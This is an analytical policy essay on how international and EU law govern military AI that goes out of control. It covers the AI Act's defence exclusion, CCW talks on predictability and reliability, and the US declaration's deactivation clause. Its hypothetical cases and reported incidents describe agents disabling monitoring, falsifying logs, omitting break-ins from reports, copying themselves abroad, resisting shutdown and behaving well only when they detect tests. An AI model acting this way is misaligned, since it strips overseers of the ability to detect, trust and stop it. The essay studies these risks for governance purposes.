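The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3, states need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. Matters relating to national defence fall outside the convention without that condition. The exclusion is also not limited to matters that relate exclusively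 to defence, so a ministry could plausibly argue that it covers everything its logistics agent does for the armed forces, including supplying blankets. The drafters had little freedom to change this because the organisation's 1949 statute excludes national defence from its work.

At least two national AI safety and security institutes have remits that do not exclude defence. When the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it emphasised national security and announced cooperation with the defence ministry's laboratory. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department but has the task of evaluating models with the Pentagon and other agencies. These institutes may well be the civilian bodies best placed to understand a military agent. But they mainly test companies' models, and neither government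 gave its institute authority to inspect the armed forces. National institutes also meet in an international network, one of several venues that the United Nations report calls "thematic, partial and ad hoc".

### A defence agent under EU law

Whether the EU exclusion is total depends on the difference between a model and a system. A model is the trained network, and a system is the product that someone builds around it, with an interface, tools and permissions. The act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of tasks competently and can go into many different systems (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 111*).

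Suppose a company trains such a model with 6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and sells access to it across the EU. The act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, so the presumption covers this one. The company must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Recital 110* includes among those risks "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that make copies of themselves, which are very close to the first two test cases. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice also commit to assessing the risk of loss of control. The act takes effect in stages, and the European Commission says its rules for general-purpose models already apply.

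A defence contractor obtains a copy of the model, fine-tunes it on military documents and trains it to stop refusing requests about cyberattacks. This takes another 10²³ operations in total. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a firm that modifies a model normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computing power. Here a third would be 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and the contractor has used one two-hundredth of that. Although the contractor has changed the behaviour that matters most for safety, it probably takes on no duties for the model.

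The contractor then gives the model access to a network, a set of tools and permission to act, and delivers the finished agent only to the ministry. The act's system-level duties do not apply to this agent. If the contractor had sold a similar agent as a safety component for a city's water supply, the act would have classed it as high-risk and required risk management, automatic logs and human oversight.

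| Step | What it is in law | Duties under the AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company sells the base model in the EU | A general-purpose model with systemic risk | Apply, including assessment of control and self-replication |
| The contractor fine-tunes a copy | A modification well below the one-third mark | The company keeps its duties for the base model; the contractor probably gains none |
| The contractor delivers an agent to the ministry alone | A system exclusively for defence | Do not apply to the system |
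| The ministry operates the agent | Military use | Do not apply |
| The ministry lends the agent to a flood-relief agency | Civilian use | Apply again to that use |

The claim that a company still has duties for the base model is inferred from the wording of *Article 2*. The military exclusion mentions only "AI systems", while the research exclusions mention "AI systems or AI models", which suggests that the legislators named models when they wanted to exempt them. It would also be strange if gaining one military customer ended a company's duties towards thousands of civilian customers.

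The inference is weaker for a model that a company trains for a defence ministry and never offers to anyone else. The military exclusion doesn't mention such models, but the company could argue that it never placed the model on the market. A government could add that *Article 2* leaves member states' competences over national security untouched "in any event". It is similarly unclear whether the original company's duties extend to a military version that it makes itself, rather than one made by a contractor. They might cover that version as a later stage of the same model, or they might not because only a ministry receives it.

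### What the surviving duties are worth

The surviving duties reach some defence systems indirectly, so the exclusion is not total. They apply to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. An American developer that sells its model both in Europe and to the Pentagon must therefore assess the base model for loss of control, although the EU has no authority over the Pentagon. If the assessment shows that the model tends to resist shutdown, and the developer corrects this in training, the military version may well inherit the correction.

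But the company assesses a model that differs from the one the ministry uses. The United Nations report concludes that evaluators must examine the whole deployed system, including its tools, environment and users, but for defence, EU law keeps the duty on the model and drops the duties on everything around it. The company can test whether its model looks for passwords in a simulated network, but not what a fine-tuned version will do on a classified network whose layout the company doesn't know, with permissions that someone else chose. The ministry also chooses its own task set-ups and filters, and the incidents at OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that faulty set-ups and missing filters contribute to bad behaviour.

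The surviving duties give uneven protection across the three cases. They may make the cyber agent less likely to break into the telephone company, but they do not require anyone to monitor the agent or end its run. In the logistics agent's case, the company must guard the weights it holds, but the copy escapes from the ministry's network, which the ministry guards. The exclusion may even stop applying once the copy is running abroad, since a copy whose plans nobody reads is hardly in use for a military purpose. That would help little, because the act places its duties on those who supply or use a system, and no one is deliberately doing either.

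The exclusion affects the escalation case least, because escalation arises between two systems that both work as intended. The company that made one side's model has no access to the other side's system, and whether to adopt the readiness measures that both systems propose is the kind of decision the exclusion was meant to leave to governments.

European case law offers a second reason to doubt that the exclusion is total, at least for national security. In *The AI Act National Security Exception*, published on the constitutional law forum Verfassungsblog, Vogiatzoglou explains that the EU's Court of Justice distinguishes what a state does directly from what it requires private firms to do. If a national security measure places obligations on companies in a field that EU law covers, EU rules apply and the court can review the measure. The AI Act exempts national security "regardless of the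 type of entity", which appears to give states a wider exemption than the case law does. Vogiatzoglou suggests that a future ruling might make the act's scope consistent with the case law, and notes that national security, which is exempt, is hard to distinguish in practice from public security, which is not. These arguments concern security agencies more than armed forces, and a court might be less willing to extend them to a weapons contractor. Operators of military agents also cannot base their plans on such a ruling, because it may never come.

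The AI Act is a partial counterexample to the claimed gap. It requires the company to address loss of control, but this duty covers the model inside the system and applies before the ministry switches the system on. Whether the company must report an incident on a military network is a separate and difficult question. The UN bodies and the Council of Europe convention do not go this far.

### Why states exclude defence, and the critics' reply

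Governments give several reasons for the exclusion. The most formal is treaty competence, meaning that an organisation can regulate only what its members have empowered it to. The AI Act is a law about trade within Europe. Its first recital, in the text published by the Council of the EU, gives its purpose as improving the functioning of the internal market. In *Recital 24*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the legislators justify the military exclusion by the special nature of defence policy and by Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state.

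This argument is strong for defence ministries but weaker for their contractors. The EU may well lack the power to regulate how armed forces use an agent, but it plainly has power over companies that sell software. It could have exempted ministries while requiring their suppliers to test an agent before delivery. The member states chose the broader exemption. They may have had good reasons, such as avoiding delays to urgent military orders, but the treaties did not clearly require it.

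Sovereignty is a broader objection, which some states raise well beyond military matters. When the General Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel, a US representative rejected the idea of such a body, saying "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies", as quoted by the Inquirer. The objection would apply equally to a Panel that studied only civilian uses of AI. It is also hard to reconcile with the Panel's role, because the Panel may not recommend policies and so takes no authority from governments. A government could still reasonably fear that findings about military AI would turn into political pressure. At the launch, Bengio defended the ban on recommendations by saying that they would make the Panel's work very politicised.

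Secrecy is probably the strongest practical objection. An authority that checks whether a military cyber agent stays within its limits needs to know what the limits are, which networks the agent can enter and how it failed in tests, all of which an adversary would also like to know. The Panel has members from the United States, China and Russia, and none of these states is likely to show classified logs to the others' experts. But secrecy doesn't justify a complete exclusion. Under Resolution 79/325, the Panel only has to synthesise and analyse existing research, and it could review the fair amount of research now published on how frontier models behave in wargames and cyber exercises without access to classified documents.

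Another argument for excluding defence is that it makes agreement possible. The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus a few weeks after the drafters had strengthened the exclusion, and some states would probably have refused a text without it. But excluding defence does not guarantee broad agreement. The Russian outlet CNews, in *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* ("Russia secures UN adoption of its resolution on AI development"), reports that a General Assembly committee passed a Russian draft on AI that expressly excludes military use by only 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The Western states that voted against it objected mainly to its provisions on sharing technology and preventing monopolies.

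Defenders of the exclusion also deny that it leaves military AI unregulated. One of them, Gambula, argues in Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* that defence systems must already meet procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory". On the related problem of military systems that later enter civilian use, Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi replies that checking them at that point is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected the data and trained the model, or what they assumed.

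Armed forces do test what they buy, often more thoroughly than a civilian customer would. But a certificate that a system works as specified is not evidence that it will stay within its orders in situations the specification doesn't cover. The survey of Pentagon projects described earlier also suggests that some testing is less thorough. National standards have no effect on a rival's system, which matters as much as one's own in the escalation case. Some critics would go further and regulate dangerous models regardless of who uses them, which would remove the need for a military exclusion at the model level.

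Of the reasons recital 24 gives for excluding defence, the most relevant to the choice of forum is that public international law, which governs defence policy, is "the more appropriate legal framework" for military AI. This is a good reason for attacks, on which international law has many rules. It is weaker for an agent that breaks into a neutral country's telephone company, a copy of an agent running on a rented server, or two AI advisers that drive up each other's threat assessments, because states have yet to agree on specific rules for these cases. The UN's general forums for AI may not take them up either.

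## Predictability and reliability in the autonomous weapons talks

The EU AI Act treats public international law as the better framework for military AI. States have come closest to writing specific rules of that kind in the CCW, the 1980 convention on conventional weapons. Its parties took up autonomous weapons in 2013 by calling an informal meeting of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they gave the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) until 2026 to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument", and left open whether the instrument would be a treaty or something weaker. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, kept a running draft known as the rolling text. The group adopted its final report in September 2026.

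The group's mandate does not mention misalignment or loss of control. But for a time its drafts included a request that states ensure autonomous weapons were predictable and reliable, and a weapon that exceeds its orders is not predictable in any useful sense. The drafts might therefore have addressed part of the problem without naming it. How large a part depends on which systems the rules cover and what has to be predictable.

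Most of the evidence about what delegates wanted comes from transcripts that the UN produces with speech-recognition software. These transcripts are not official records. The software often transcribes "LAWS" as "laws" and sometimes as "loss", so a delegate's exact words may differ from the transcript.

### The two gates

The main prohibition in the drafts covers a misbehaving system only if the system fits the group's characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) and its effects in attack fail a test taken from international humanitarian law (IHL).

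The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, keeps the usual idea of a LAWS as a system that finds and engages targets by itself, and specifies that it must include at least one weapon. A system still counts if a human set the target's parameters beforehand. On 4 September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript, the chair said that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing", not the purpose it was designed for. He added that officers who have themselves picked out a particular enemy formation have chosen a specific group, but if they name only a category, such as tanks, and the system determines which tanks to hit, it remains a LAWS.

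The second gate prohibits using LAWS "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". Suppose a commander wants to send a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, to destroy military radars within ten kilometres. If nobody can tell whether it will mistake a civilian airport's weather radar for a military one, the commander cannot anticipate whom it will kill, and so cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Restricting the munition to a valley with no civilian radar might solve the problem, so whether the prohibition applies can depend on where the weapon is used.

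The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as a guardian of IHL, considers this paragraph essential. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues that, together, this paragraph and the clause on predictability and reliability put into practice the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. That is a good reason to want both, and it also places both firmly within the law of targeting.

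### What the four words mean

Predictability and reliability usually appeared in the drafts alongside traceability and explainability. The British delegate pointed out that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" are widely used technical terms with no distinct legal meaning. A speaker from Nottingham University offered definitions in the 3 September session, transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

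On these definitions, reliability is the probability that the system functions correctly and has the effects its users anticipate. Predictability is the ability to anticipate its outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions. A system can have one without the other. A munition that always drifts thirty metres to the left in a strong wind is predictable but unreliable. One that hits the right target 999 times in 1,000 and does something baffling the other time is quite reliable, but nobody can predict its failures.

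Explainability means that people can understand the system's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Traceability means that someone has kept enough records to reconstruct them afterwards. The British delegate warned against the common misreading of traceability as tracing a weapon back to the officer responsible for it. The term concerns the data, life cycle and decision logic behind an AI system's output, which an investigator would need in order to learn why an agent had left its permitted network.

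### How the words came and went

An unusual amount happened to the four words in one year. The dates below come from the list of documents that UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, keeps for the group.

| Date | Text | The four terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before December 2025 | Earlier rolling texts | Language on predictability, reliability and traceability |
| 18 December 2025 | Rolling text | None |
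| 7 July 2026 | Draft final report | All four; functions must be "adequately" predictable and reliable |
| 2 September 2026 | The chair's suggested changes | All four, without "adequately" |
| 3 September 2026 | Revised draft report | Explainability gone; "adequately" back, but only for reliability |
| Night of 4–5 September 2026 | Adopted report | None |

Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, writes that some observers at an online consultation in January complained that previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability had been omitted in December. The chair had streamlined parts of the text to avoid duplication, which may fully explain the omission. By July the text included these words again, along with "explainable".

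Even the strongest version of the clause was a recommendation, since it told states what they "should" do. In September, states argued about whether to keep the clause at all. The United States preferred to delete it. Its delegate objected to some of the terminology and complained that this part of the draft no longer showed the purpose of the measures, which the United States considers to be compliance with IHL. Israel also supported deletion. It thought the terms set unclear standards and was especially worried about "traceable".

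Türkiye's objection was narrower. Its delegate said that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for systems that learn, and that the clause, read literally, might demand a guarantee that nobody can give for any complex system, including human operators. She asked for a qualifier such as "adequately" or "reasonably". Australia, France, Japan and Singapore had wanted something similar the day before. Pakistan, one of the clause's strongest defenders, was happy to accept a qualifier and denied that anyone was seeking absolute predictability. It also asked how states could ensure accountability without traceability. Switzerland asked how a commander could comply with IHL, for instance when estimating collateral damage, without being able to predict a weapon's effects.

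Many delegations were willing to add "adequately", so a compromise looked close. The chair set the clause aside for further work. On the evening of Friday 4 September he stopped the clock, a diplomatic device for formally meeting a deadline that has passed, and the parties continued in a closed room. They finished in the early hours of Saturday. According to Human Rights Watch, their report does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

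In den Bosch presented the report the following week, in a meeting transcribed as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said its measures for reducing risk rest on one requirement, that people can understand how armed forces will use LAWS and what effects to expect in different circumstances. Earlier drafts already contained this requirement, with the four terms as one way to meet it. The group seems to have kept the general requirement and dropped the clause that made it more specific.

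The final bargaining took place off the record, so it is hard to tell who was responsible for the cut. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the report in general, but does not name the state that insisted on this change. The United States and Israel are the obvious candidates because both had requested the deletion. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States sought flexibility in the text, including on human judgement, and that both it and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute to a text developed over three years.

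The cut may matter less than the complaints suggest. According to the United Nations transcript for 2 September, a speaker for Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security had argued that it would be better to spread the substance of the four terms through the text than to list them as labels in one clause. In the speaker's view, the prohibition on effects that nobody can anticipate already covers predictability, the paragraphs on testing and bias cover reliability, and the duty to understand a system's capabilities covers explainability. The speaker considered traceability less well covered and suggested adding a sentence asking states to keep records, such as operational logs, so that they could review how a system had functioned.

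This argument is convincing for targeting but less so for loss of control. The prohibition concerns a weapon's effects in attack, whereas predictability under the Nottingham definition also includes the system's behaviour. An agent that probes for passwords, disables a monitoring tool or edits its own log may have no effects in attack, even though its operators plainly did not predict its behaviour. A clause on predictable behaviour could have covered this, but it might not have. The ICRC describes the July version in one place as covering the "operation and functioning" of LAWS and in another as covering their identification, selection and engagement functions, and a government could have chosen the second, narrower reading.

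### What ten thousand clean tests prove

Any standard of adequate reliability would have to rest on tests, so it matters what tests can establish. Suppose a developer tests an autonomous munition 10,000 times and it never attacks the wrong object. The true failure rate need not be zero. If it is *p*, and the tests are independent, the chance of 10,000 successes in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 10,000 times. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.0003. So the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, because a weapon with a higher rate than this would have produced a perfect record less than one time in twenty. (Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three: with no failures in *n* tests, the bound is roughly 3 divided by *n*.)

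This is a respectable result, but at the upper bound, an armed force that used the munition 50,000 times in a war could still expect 15 attacks on the wrong object. The failures might also happen together, because if every munition runs the same software, one misleading pattern on the ground can fool all those that fly over it. In that case, the tests were less independent than the calculation assumed.

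The bound also holds only if use resembles the tests. Ten thousand trials in a clear desert are weak evidence of how a weapon will perform in a foggy port where the enemy has put out decoys. The GGE discussed this point at length, though nobody put it in statistical terms. According to the ICRC's summary, the July draft called for tests in "realistic and variable operational environments". By 2 September the word "variable" was gone, and the speaker for Utrecht University warned that the new wording would allow testing in a limited range of environments unlike those of actual use. The speaker proposed "representative and anticipated" environments instead. Mexico and Ukraine also wanted realism, while the United Kingdom asked whether simulations were necessary in every case. "Representative" would have been the best of the proposed words, because the calculation assumes that the test environments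 represent those of actual use.

A model that behaves differently when it is being tested breaks the assumption that tests show how a weapon will behave in use, and more realistic test conditions cannot fix this. Suppose the munition's model recognises 99% of 10,000 tests as tests and behaves impeccably in them, whatever it would do in war. Only the other 100 tests carry information about its conduct in war, and 100 clean tests give an upper bound of about 3% on its failure rate, a hundred times higher than the developer believes. If the model recognises every test, a perfect record is compatible with any failure rate in use, including 100%, and another 90,000 tests of the same kind would not help. The developer can't tell which of these situations applies, because the test report looks the same in all of them.

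In the July 2026 incidents, OpenAI's agents reasoned at length about how an automated scorer would judge them, and the UK's AI Security Institute could not establish whether its agents believed their surroundings were real. Nothing in the incidents shows a model passing its tests in order to misbehave later, but a system that forms beliefs about its own evaluation could in principle act on them. Weapons testers have been able to rely on the usual calculations well enough until now because a conventional missile has no such beliefs.

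A predictability rule could still require developers of such a model to run the same task with and without the signs of a test, for example by replaying recorded operational data, and to treat any difference in behaviour as a failure. This would catch a crude version of the problem but might miss a subtle one. The rule could also require logs that the system cannot alter, which seems wise because some of OpenAI's agents showed interest in altering their logs. It could also require new tests after every significant modification. The December rolling text recommended a legal review in that situation, though the United States and Russia both opposed the equivalent paragraph in September.

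The most dependable demand is to limit what the system can do, which reduces the need to predict what it will do. The December text already suggested restrictions on the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of engagements. If a munition carries one warhead and has fuel for ten kilometres, its operators know the worst case even if they know nothing about its failure rate. For AI, "limited" may be the more useful requirement in the phrase "anticipated and limited". However, limits are easier to apply to a drone than to a software agent. For example, OpenAI's agents built themselves a message board even though OpenAI meant each of them to work alone.

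### The three cases at the gates

The cyber agent that breaks into a telephone company is the hardest of the three cases to classify. The chair's emphasis on capability supports including it, because an agent that can find a telephone exchange and shut it down can do more than draw a map. But the characterisation requires a weapon, and many governments would deny that a reconnaissance agent is one. The draft of 3 September also contained the words "with force", which the Nottingham speaker wanted to remove because they are not needed to identify a weapon under IHL. For the second test, a lawyer would have to decide whether cutting telephone service in two towns is an attack, and lawyers disagree about cyber operations that disable something without physically damaging it. Switching off the logging tool and leaving the break-in out of a progress report are certainly not attacks.

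One late change narrowed the text's legal scope. Earlier drafts called for human judgement and control to keep the use of LAWS in line with international law as a whole, but Human Rights Watch reports that the final version refers only to IHL. The broader wording might have covered a break-in at a neutral country's company, which may violate that country's sovereignty whether or not it is an attack.

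The result changes if the agent is armed. Suppose it controls a group of attack drones, has orders only to observe, and destroys a radar to make its mapping task easier. The agent is now plainly a LAWS, and it has had an effect in attack that its commander did not anticipate. The cause, whether misalignment, a software bug or bad data, makes no difference to the prohibition. The December text also asked states to ensure that a system cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. This is the closest the drafts come to a rule against exceeding orders. A similar provision was still in the text on 4 September, when Türkiye recorded its understanding that the paragraph does not rule out autonomous functions within human-authorised parameters.

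The prohibition on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate offers less protection than it appears to. A commander with a report of 10,000 tests without a failure would reasonably believe that the drones' effects can be anticipated, and would learn otherwise only when the drones fired.

The logistics agent is not a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS), because it plans deliveries, has no weapon attached and engages no targets. A closer case would be an autonomous drone whose targeting model copies itself to a server abroad. The drone would be a LAWS but the copy would not, because it would no longer be part of a combination that includes a weapon. India proposed in September that states should prevent the "diversion, theft or illicit acquisition" of LAWS. A government might take that as a reason to guard the model's weights as carefully as the drone itself. The wording fits theft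 by a person better than a model copying itself, though most of the precautions would be the same.

In the escalation case, officers approve every proposal, so neither system engages anything "without intervention by a human operator", and no attack has taken place. More fundamentally, both systems may be perfectly predictable and reliable, because the escalation comes from how they react to each other. By contrast, two autonomous air defences that shot at each other's drones would both be LAWS. On a demanding reading of the December text, the commander of one would have to consider the other's likely reaction as part of "the circumstances of their use". A state could do this only by guessing how its opponent's system works.

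### Could this language house the risk?

There is a respectable case that the GGE's language could accommodate loss of control, and some of it comes, unexpectedly, from Russia. On 3 September the Russian delegate proposed adding a passage that, he said, the group had agreed by consensus in 2019. As he read it out, states should consider the "risk of loss of control of the system", among other risks, during design, development, testing and deployment. South Korea thought the passage worth considering as a replacement for a disputed paragraph on design. If a CCW consensus text already names the risk, the subject is not foreign to the forum.

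The sentence Russia proposed may be useful whatever the motives behind it, but those motives deserve some caution. Russia also wanted to return to the milder 2019 wording, under which states consider such risks "as appropriate", and to delete the paragraph telling states to take the group's prohibitions and measures into account at the design stage. The following week it told the parties it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions on these weapons.

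Other features of the talks support the same conclusion. The December text allows the characterisation to be modified later. Switzerland argued that the clauses on testing and understanding can serve purposes beyond compliance with IHL because they are recommendations. A duty to keep logs, or to test in representative conditions, would help investigators of a runaway system as much as those of an unlawful strike.

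On the opposing view, all this language concerns targeting, and anyone who reads loss of control into it is finding what they hope to find. The history of the drafts supports this view more than the wording of any single draft. The American delegate wanted to tie testing, understanding and the reduction of bias expressly to compliance with IHL, and even defenders of the text such as Pakistan and Ireland were open to that. According to Human Rights Watch, the final report also drops references to design and development, the stages where misalignment usually originates. Türkiye stated for the record that the passages containing "must" only reflect obligations each state already has, and that the references to human control create no new legal standards.

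The second view describes the report that states adopted more accurately, though the first is right about what the forum could do about armed systems if its members wanted to. A weapon that escapes its commander's control raises problems of targeting as well as control, and the CCW has terms for discussing them and a separate draft clause on deactivation. It has no comparable terms for a planning agent, a copied model or a pair of advisers, and none of the delegations heard on 2 and 3 September asked for any.

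The adopted report does not disprove the claimed gap, because it is not binding and does not oblige anyone to prevent, stop or report a loss of control outside the use of weapons. States that build advanced military AI did accept it, including the United States, Russia and China, and most texts on the subject do not have that support.

### The mandate to 2028

The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, with a recommendation that the parties endorse its elements and decide by consensus how to continue. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a ban on autonomous weapons, counted 66 parties willing to negotiate a treaty on the basis of the draft. By the end of the September session the number had risen to 70 of the 128 parties, but under the consensus rule a majority is not enough to start negotiations. Austria warned before the conference that another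 mandate only to deliberate would resolve none of the outstanding issues.

Seven countries, including Austria and Brazil, tried and failed to launch negotiations on a set of rules. Alabama Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that the parties agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, and that activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking anything stronger. According to the Turkish outlet Anews, the mandate gives a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, stressed that the path to a binding protocol was "still open", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and again called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons.

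The choice of verb may matter less than the campaigners fear. Developing an instrument is a more definite task than formulating elements of one, and the new group can reopen anything its predecessor left out, since Germany, Ireland and Norway all described the September text as a starting point. The mandate therefore leaves room to address weapons that contain a frontier model. Delegates could restore the predictability clause with "adequately" in front of it, add the Utrecht proposal on logs, and take over the 2019 reference to loss of control. None of these changes would require a new subject, and the first two are already largely drafted.

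The mandate is still limited to LAWS, however. An instrument on LAWS could govern the armed version of the first test case, but its application to the unarmed cyber agent would remain doubtful, and it would not cover the logistics agent or the two advisory systems unless the parties widened the mandate. Every word of the new text also requires consensus, so the governments that asked in September 2026 for the predictability clause to be removed can block its return in 2028.

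## The commitment to deactivate military AI that behaves in unintended ways

An armed force may be able to stop an AI system even if it cannot predict what the system will do. The broadest international commitment to that ability is in the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a non-binding text that the United States presented in February 2023 and had revised by November of that year. The last of its ten measures, paragraph J, deals with systems that behave in unintended ways.

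### The safeguard clause and its ancestors

Under paragraph J, states "should implement appropriate safeguards to mitigate risks of failures in military AI capabilities". The paragraph's two examples of safeguards are "the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences" and the ability to respond when deployed systems "demonstrate unintended behavior", for example by disengaging or deactivating them. Because deactivation is only an example of a response, a state that instead cut a misbehaving agent's network access would still be following the clause.

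The February 2023 version was firmer. As Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces it, states should "design and engineer" their systems to have both abilities, and should add other safeguards against "serious failures". The revision turned the built-in off switch into an option, though it also removed the word "serious", so the clause now covers small failures too. (It also dropped a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons, which Firstpost had quoted alongside the deactivation clause.)

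The idea is older than the Declaration. In February 2020, the US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI. Under one of them, "governable", it committed to build systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to be able to disengage or deactivate those that show unintended behaviour. NATO's principles of October 2021 kept both abilities but described deactivation as one possible step. The Declaration's February 2023 draft closely follows the department's wording, while paragraph J of the final text is closer to NATO's.

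This account of paragraph J's origin is an inference from the wording. In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) trace the Declaration's measure on bias to the Pentagon and NATO principles, but they name no source for paragraph J. Steene is a Pentagon official who helped to develop the Declaration.

In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, which advised the Pentagon on technology, proposed a principle under which humans or automatic mechanisms could deactivate systems that showed "unintended escalatory or other behavior". The Pentagon's version of the principle mentions neither escalation nor automatic deactivation.

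### Who has endorsed it

Support grew quickly at first. Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsing states on 1 November 2023, and Wang reported in the South China Morning Post that the number had reached 45 less than two weeks later. The endorsers included Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not China. DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* noted that Russia had not endorsed the document either, and suggested that both countries may have objected more to who wrote it than to what it said. By March 2024 there were 54 endorsers, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

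The Declaration's measures are worded as things states "should" do, but the endorsing states declare that they "will" implement them, publicise their commitment and release "appropriate information" about what they have done. Each government decides what information is appropriate. The Declaration also calls for military AI to be auditable but, as Steene and Jenks point out, only by a state's own defence personnel.

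It is uncertain whether the United States kept the Political Declaration active in 2025 and 2026. It had planned a regular dialogue, and the first plenary, in March 2024, drew 161 participants from 60 countries and planned three working groups. There is little public sign of similar activity since the change of administration in January 2025. Washington later voted against the General Assembly's resolution on military AI and refused to sign the 2026 REAIM declaration, but neither decision repudiates the Political Declaration. A government that prefers national guidelines might well object least to its own text. Because the declaration is non-binding, however, it could fall out of use without any state withdrawing from it.

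### Wider than weapons

The Declaration defines AI broadly enough to include applications that perform tasks "purely in the digital realm". According to Steene and Jenks, "military AI capabilities" include payroll and recruitment software, intelligence tools and decision-support systems as well as weapons. They add that paragraph J applies even to capabilities unrelated to an attack, and that lawful conduct may have unintended consequences. The systems in all three test cases therefore fall within the scope of paragraph J.

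The CCW's scope is much narrower, though it may have widened. Its final characterisation of LAWS requires weapons and technological components "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required functional integration. Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the new wording could cover parts of a loose network, such as a program that analyses sensor data and passes the result to an autonomous weapon. On this reading, the CCW's text would cover some targeting software, but still not a delivery planner or an AI adviser whose proposals go to an officer.

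The Declaration is broad, but that does not make it easy to apply to frontier models. Behaviour is unintended only if it departs from some intention, and paragraph H asks states to give every capability "explicit, well-defined uses". Payroll software has such a use, but an agent ordered to map a network has an objective and may choose among thousands of actions that nobody listed as allowed or forbidden. Steene and Jenks recognise that a vaguer use makes unintended results more likely. It also makes them harder to notice, and nobody will deactivate a system until they notice that something is wrong.

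### The CCW's own deactivation clause

Paragraph III.7.D of the December 2025 rolling text from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems recommended that states ensure these weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner", have mechanisms to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves, or both. A loitering munition that nobody can recall could meet this recommendation by destroying itself after an hour.

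Paragraph J is a response to unintended behaviour of any kind, while Paragraph III.7.D is one of several measures for maintaining the human judgement and control needed to comply with international law. No particular event triggers Paragraph III.7.D. Neither text specifies how quickly deactivation must happen.

Public statements about the September 2026 report do not make clear what happened to the CCW clause on deactivation. The chair mentioned no changes to deactivation when he presented the main changes in his draft of 3 September, according to the United Nations transcript. Delegates then moved the paragraphs on human control to an informal evening session. The neighbouring provision on mission parameters was still in the text on 4 September, according to that day's transcript. The following week, however, France listed it among the elements missing from the adopted report, so the list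 of measures evidently changed in the last hours.

Some version of the deactivation clause seems more likely than not to have survived, because France did not list it as absent and Human Rights Watch does not mention it among the deletions. But an omission from two lists is weak evidence. In a statement transcribed by the United Nations, Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control, and the deactivation clause had been part of that guidance.

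### Five steps to a stopped system

Deactivation requires five things, though both texts treat it as a single ability. A person or monitoring program has to notice the behaviour, and someone with authority has to decide to stop the system. The command then has to reach the system, the system has to stop, and no copy can be left running elsewhere.

Suppose each of the first four steps works 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all four work is 0.95⁴, or about 81%, so the system would keep running in almost one incident in five. If the last step is equally reliable, the chance that all five work is about 77%. For an overall success rate of 99%, each of the five steps would have to work about 99.8% of the time.

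In practice the steps are not independent. For example, nine incidents in ten might be simple bugs, in which the first four steps always work. In the tenth, the agent has falsified its log or an enemy is jamming the network, and each step works only half the time. Each step still has an average success rate of 95%, and all four succeed in about 91% of incidents, which is more than if the steps were independent. But in the difficult incidents, all four succeed only 6% of the time. A defence ministry that looked only at the overall success rate would think its safeguards had improved, although they would nearly always fail in the incidents that worried it most.

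A single problem can cause more than one step in deactivation to fail. A false log can hide the behaviour and later lead the operator to believe that the shutdown worked. Jamming can block both the warning to headquarters and the shutdown command sent back. An exhausted duty officer may miss the alarm or hesitate after seeing it.

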